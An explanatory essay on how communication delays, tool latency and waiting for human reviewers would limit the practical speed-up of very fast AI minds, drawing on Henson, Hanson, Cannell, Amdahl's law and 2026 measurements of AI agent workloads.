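At the full speed of light, this comes to 300 metres. Henson therefore pictured each community as a hollow sphere 300 metres in diameter, deep in the ocean for cooling. Its surface area would be about 283,000 square metres. If each mind occupied a 10-centimetre cube, a single layer would hold 28 million minds and use more than half a terawatt of power.

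If a community of minds on the surface of a sphere ran ten times faster, the sphere would have to be a tenth as wide and would have room for only a hundredth as many minds. At the lower speed of 10,000 times human speed, the sphere could be 30 kilometres across and hold 280 billion minds.

Some of Henson's longer delays are wrong. He gave three subjective days for a round trip to the far side of the Earth, about twice as long as light would need. He gave 2,169 years for a round trip to the far side of the Earth's orbit, but light makes that trip in 33 minutes, or 63 subjective years at a million-fold speedup. The error matters because he argued against surrounding a star with computers partly on the grounds that two thousand years was too long a wait for a single political community, whereas 63 years is less than a human lifetime.

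The economist Robin Hanson replied to Henson in *Henson On Ems*. He found most of the calculation reasonable, but he disputed the assumptions behind it. (His summary also gave the 300-metre diameter as a radius.) Henson expected people to run as fast as possible because quick thinking is attractive. Hanson replied that running a million times faster should cost a million times more, and that ems, his word for whole brain emulations, might not be able to afford it.

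Hanson's objection about cost is weaker if the price per hour rises in proportion to speed. The price per thought then stays the same, because the faster mind gets more done in each hour, and speed becomes expensive mainly when the mind sits idle waiting for something. But Shan and colleagues found that faster service costs more per token on present chips, so the objection has more force for today's language models than for Hanson's ems.

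Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a society of ems, or emulated human brains, that run at different speeds. The cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed, and most run at about 1,000 times human speed. Managers and programmers run fast, and city centres generally house faster ems than the outskirts do. Ems can meet comfortably in virtual reality if signals arrive within their reaction time, so 1,000-fold ems must be within 15 kilometres of each other.

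That limit corresponds to a subjective round trip of 0.1 seconds. It would shrink to 1.5 kilometres at a 10,000-fold speedup and 15 metres at a million-fold. These distances are a twentieth of Henson's only because Henson allows a delay of two seconds. That delay is tolerable in a conversation but would be very awkward for people trying to use the same virtual object.

Financial firms already pay to put fast machines close together. Henson quotes a talk by the technologist Kevin Slavin, who described trading firms moving into hollowed-out buildings near New York's main internet connection because firms further away were eight microseconds behind. A signal travels 1.6 kilometres through fibre in that time. The traders are racing each other to a deal rather than conversing, so their example supports clustering only where being first is an advantage.

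### Whether distant groups would drift apart

Cannell thought that fast societies would break up. He divided the time a message takes to arrive by the length of a basic step of human thought, about a millisecond. In prehistory, when news took months to cross a continent, the ratio was over a billion. New words and beliefs arose faster than they could spread, so languages and cultures split. Today the ratio is in the hundreds, and cultures seem to be converging.

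A million-fold speed-up would bring the ratio back to about 100 million, a level Cannell compared to that of the Roman Empire and of America before the Civil War. At a billion-fold speed-up, conditions would resemble prehistory, and he thought world governments and even global markets would be unlikely or impossible.

By Cannell's own measure, communication delay would be a minor problem for a 10,000-fold society. In its subjective time, it would wait at most about half an hour for an answer from anywhere on Earth, and no society before the telegraph could get an answer from another continent that quickly. Even his comparison for a million-fold society seems too pessimistic. A reply would take a little over two subjective days, while the Pony Express took about ten days to carry a letter one way from Missouri to California.

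Hanson also doubted that communication delay determines how large a culture can be. People had integrated cultures when messages took weeks, and many separate cultures remain even though messages now arrive almost instantly. He noted that the size of cities has depended more on how far people can commute in an hour. He accepted that ems might form some kind of organisational unit within the distance at which they can converse easily, but he expected them to have important dealings over longer distances too.

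One of Cannell's readers answered more simply that distant minds would write longer messages, as people did when letters were slow. Suppose two AIs running at 10,000-fold are on opposite sides of a continent and need 30 rounds of offers to agree on a contract. Sending the offers one by one would take 3 hours and 20 minutes of subjective time. If the first AI sends all its terms at once, including the trade-offs it would accept, it could have an answer in under seven subjective minutes plus the other AI's thinking time.

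Bandwidth also shrinks in subjective terms, but it remains ample for text. A link that carries a gigabyte per second delivers 100 kilobytes per subjective second to a mind running 10,000 times faster than a human's, which is roughly 4,000 times as much text as a person can read in a second.

If the other site already runs a copy of the same model, an AI could replace 30 long round trips with one by sending the copy everything it has been working on. The copy could then negotiate on the spot and send back the result. A text of 128,000 tokens is about half a megabyte, which takes half a millisecond to transmit over that link, or five subjective seconds. Henson's uploaded people would have to move an entire mind instead, and he suggested keeping a tenth of the hardware empty for such visits.

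Other readers objected that Cannell and Henson had assumed machines would be as impatient as humans. An AI could pause until the reply arrived and experience no wait. Pausing would prevent boredom, but the delay would still matter if a rival was acting in the meantime. One of Henson's readers added that even small, disunited communities could keep founding new ones, so fragmentation would not stop a fast civilisation from spreading.

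### Amdahl's law

A fast AI would mostly wait for things like programs, living cells and people, whose delays have nothing to do with the speed of light. To a mind that thinks 10,000 times faster than a human, a program that runs for one second seems to take almost three hours. A bacterium that divides every 20 minutes seems to take 139 days, and a colleague who answers after twelve hours seems to take nearly 14 years. *Superintelligence 6* summarises the writer Kevin Kelly's argument that faster thought could not speed up progress very much, because slower processes like these would soon hold it back.

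Sandberg points out that fast sensors receive a dim, noisy signal. A camera that takes pictures 10,000 times as often collects a ten-thousandth of the light in each one. Larger motors and other machinery also tend to respond more slowly.

Amdahl's law gives the effect of such delays on a whole project. Suppose that a share p of the time is thinking, which an AI does S times faster, and that the rest takes as long as before. If the project used to take one unit of time, it now takes:

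new time = (1 − p) + p ÷ S

speed-up of the project = 1 ÷ [(1 − p) + p ÷ S]

If 90% of a project is thinking and the AI thinks 10,000 times faster, the project takes 0.1 + 0.00009 of its original time, so it finishes about ten times faster. If 99% is thinking, it finishes about 99 times faster. Computer scientists use the same rule, Amdahl's law, to work out how much a program gains from extra processors.

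| Share of the project that is thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | 100 times | 10,000 times | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.99 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 99 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 91 | 909 | 1,000 |
| 99.99% | 10 | 99 | 5,000 | 10,000 |

On a project that is 90% thinking and 10% waiting, an AI that thinks 100 times faster than a human gets most of the benefit of one that thinks 10,000 times faster. Even if a year of work is 99.99% thinking, the remaining 53 minutes of unavoidable waiting would halve the faster AI's speedup to 5,000-fold.

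### How long agents wait for their tools

Several groups measured in 2026 how AI agents spend their time. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) has the most realistic data, taken from logs of about 4,300 coding sessions from 43 developers. While working on a request, agents spent about 60% of the time running tools, such as programs and tests, and about 40% generating text. If generating text took no time, the average request would finish only 1.7 times faster.

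Tool calls longer than a minute made up 4% of the total but caused 85% of the delay. Some of these calls handed work to another agent or asked the user a question, which are also logged as tool calls. The 60% therefore includes some time that a faster model would shorten.

Other measurements vary widely. Tools took 54% to 73% of the time for every model in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), whereas *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) attributes 71% to 98% of the time to the model. The type of task explains part of the difference. In *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026), tools on the agent's own computer took 39% of the time in coding but 62% when the agent had to search a collection of documents. *AgentCgroup* (2026) also counts the time to start up the agent and its workspace, which was 31% to 48% of the total. In *SPORK* (2026), tools took 16% to 37% of the time for three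 kinds of task, one of which used simulated delays.

The last column of the table applies Amdahl's law to these figures.

| Source | Time spent outside the model | Speed-up if the model took no time |
|---|---|---|
| *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* | 54–73% | 1.4–1.9 |
| Zhu and colleagues, per request | about 60% | 1.7 |
| *AgentCgroup*, including start-up | 55–60% | 1.7–1.8 |
| *Not All AI Agents Are Equal*, document search | 62% | 1.6 |
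| *Not All AI Agents Are Equal*, coding | 39% | 2.6 |
| *SPORK* | 16–37% | 2.7–6.3 |
| *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* | 2–29% | 3.4–50 |

These limits apply to how much faster today's agents could get, not to how much faster than people they could be. They also assume the tools stay as slow as they are now. The models that Zhu and colleagues logged typically produced 34 to 47 tokens a second, or three to five times human speed. If such a model spends 40 seconds generating text and 60 seconds running tools for a request, a model running at 10,000 times human speed would need about 0.02 seconds for the text. It would then wait 60 seconds for the tools, equivalent to almost a week for a person.

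### How long the work waits for people

Agents spend much more time waiting for people than for tools. Zhu and colleagues found that, over whole sessions, agents spent 92.3% of the time waiting for their users. Much of this was probably because developers had gone home and left sessions open. When the researchers capped each gap at an hour, waiting for users still took up 64.3% of the time, and generating text took up only 14.5%.

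People became the constraint at one software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change, which a colleague normally reviews before it goes in. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the records of 802 developers. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2.

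The company's total volume grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer handled about twice as many changes. Changes labelled as written by AI took about 20% longer to be merged after a reviewer first looked at them than comparable changes did. Developers chose when to start using AI, so the size of its effect is uncertain. The researchers' main estimate is that AI raised a developer's output 1.46-fold and that wider trends at the company account for the rest of the doubling.

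*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found a similar pattern among more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. AI tools raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by up to 180%, projects by 50% and software releases by only 30%. These figures slightly exaggerate the gap because, according to Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity*, the researchers calculated no effect on releases for fully autonomous agents, which cannot release software themselves. Without those agents, commits rose by 140%, a fairer comparison with the 30% rise in releases.

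Demirer and colleagues explain the gap with a model in which AI output and human effort are poor substitutes for each other. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that neither could replace any of the other. For a single stage in which both count equally, this gives:

output = (½ × AI⁻³ + ½ × human⁻³)^(−1/3)

If the human and AI contributions both start at 1 and the AI's becomes unlimited, output rises only to 1.26. Amdahl's law would allow output to double if human and AI work each took half the time, so the estimate implies a tighter bottleneck. The estimate is based on software development with the tools of 2022 to 2026, and better AI could change it by taking over more of the human stages.

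### Reorganising the work to wait less

Amdahl's law assumes a fixed plan of work, but a fast AI could change the plan. If a 10,000-fold AI reduced waiting from 10% of a project's original duration to 1%, the project would finish 99 times faster instead of 10 times faster. If waiting stayed at 10%, even infinitely fast thinking would add almost nothing. The 10,000-fold AI would also have plenty of time to look for a better plan, since one day of waiting gives it 27 subjective years.

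The company that He and colleagues studied did reorganise. The share of its pull requests that received an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. This suggests that some waiting for people results from company policy and can disappear within months. But the researchers could not measure security problems or how hard the code would be to maintain, so the company may have saved time by accepting risks that nobody has noticed yet.

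Agents can also think while they wait. *SPORK* describes a method that starts a tool before the model has finished the reasoning that leads to it, so the result arrives sooner. A reader of Henson's article suggested more broadly that a mind running a thousand times faster could manage a thousand times as many projects at once. That would keep it busy and raise its throughput, but no single project would finish sooner.

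Physical work could speed up if the equipment were smaller. *Superintelligence 5* notes Bostrom's suggestion that a fast mind might cope with a slow world by being tiny or by living in a virtual world. Hanson's 1,000-fold ems would find it natural to control a body about a millimetre tall. Small machines can react quickly, but they cannot make a chemical reaction or a clinical trial run faster.

Simulation could replace some of those experiments, and would help most where scientists already understand the underlying physics well. But a faster mind does not make the computer running the simulation any faster. If a simulation takes an hour on the best available chips, an AI thinking 10,000 times faster than a human waits more than a subjective year for the result. And if the simulation leaves out something important about the real system, the AI still has to run the experiment to find out.
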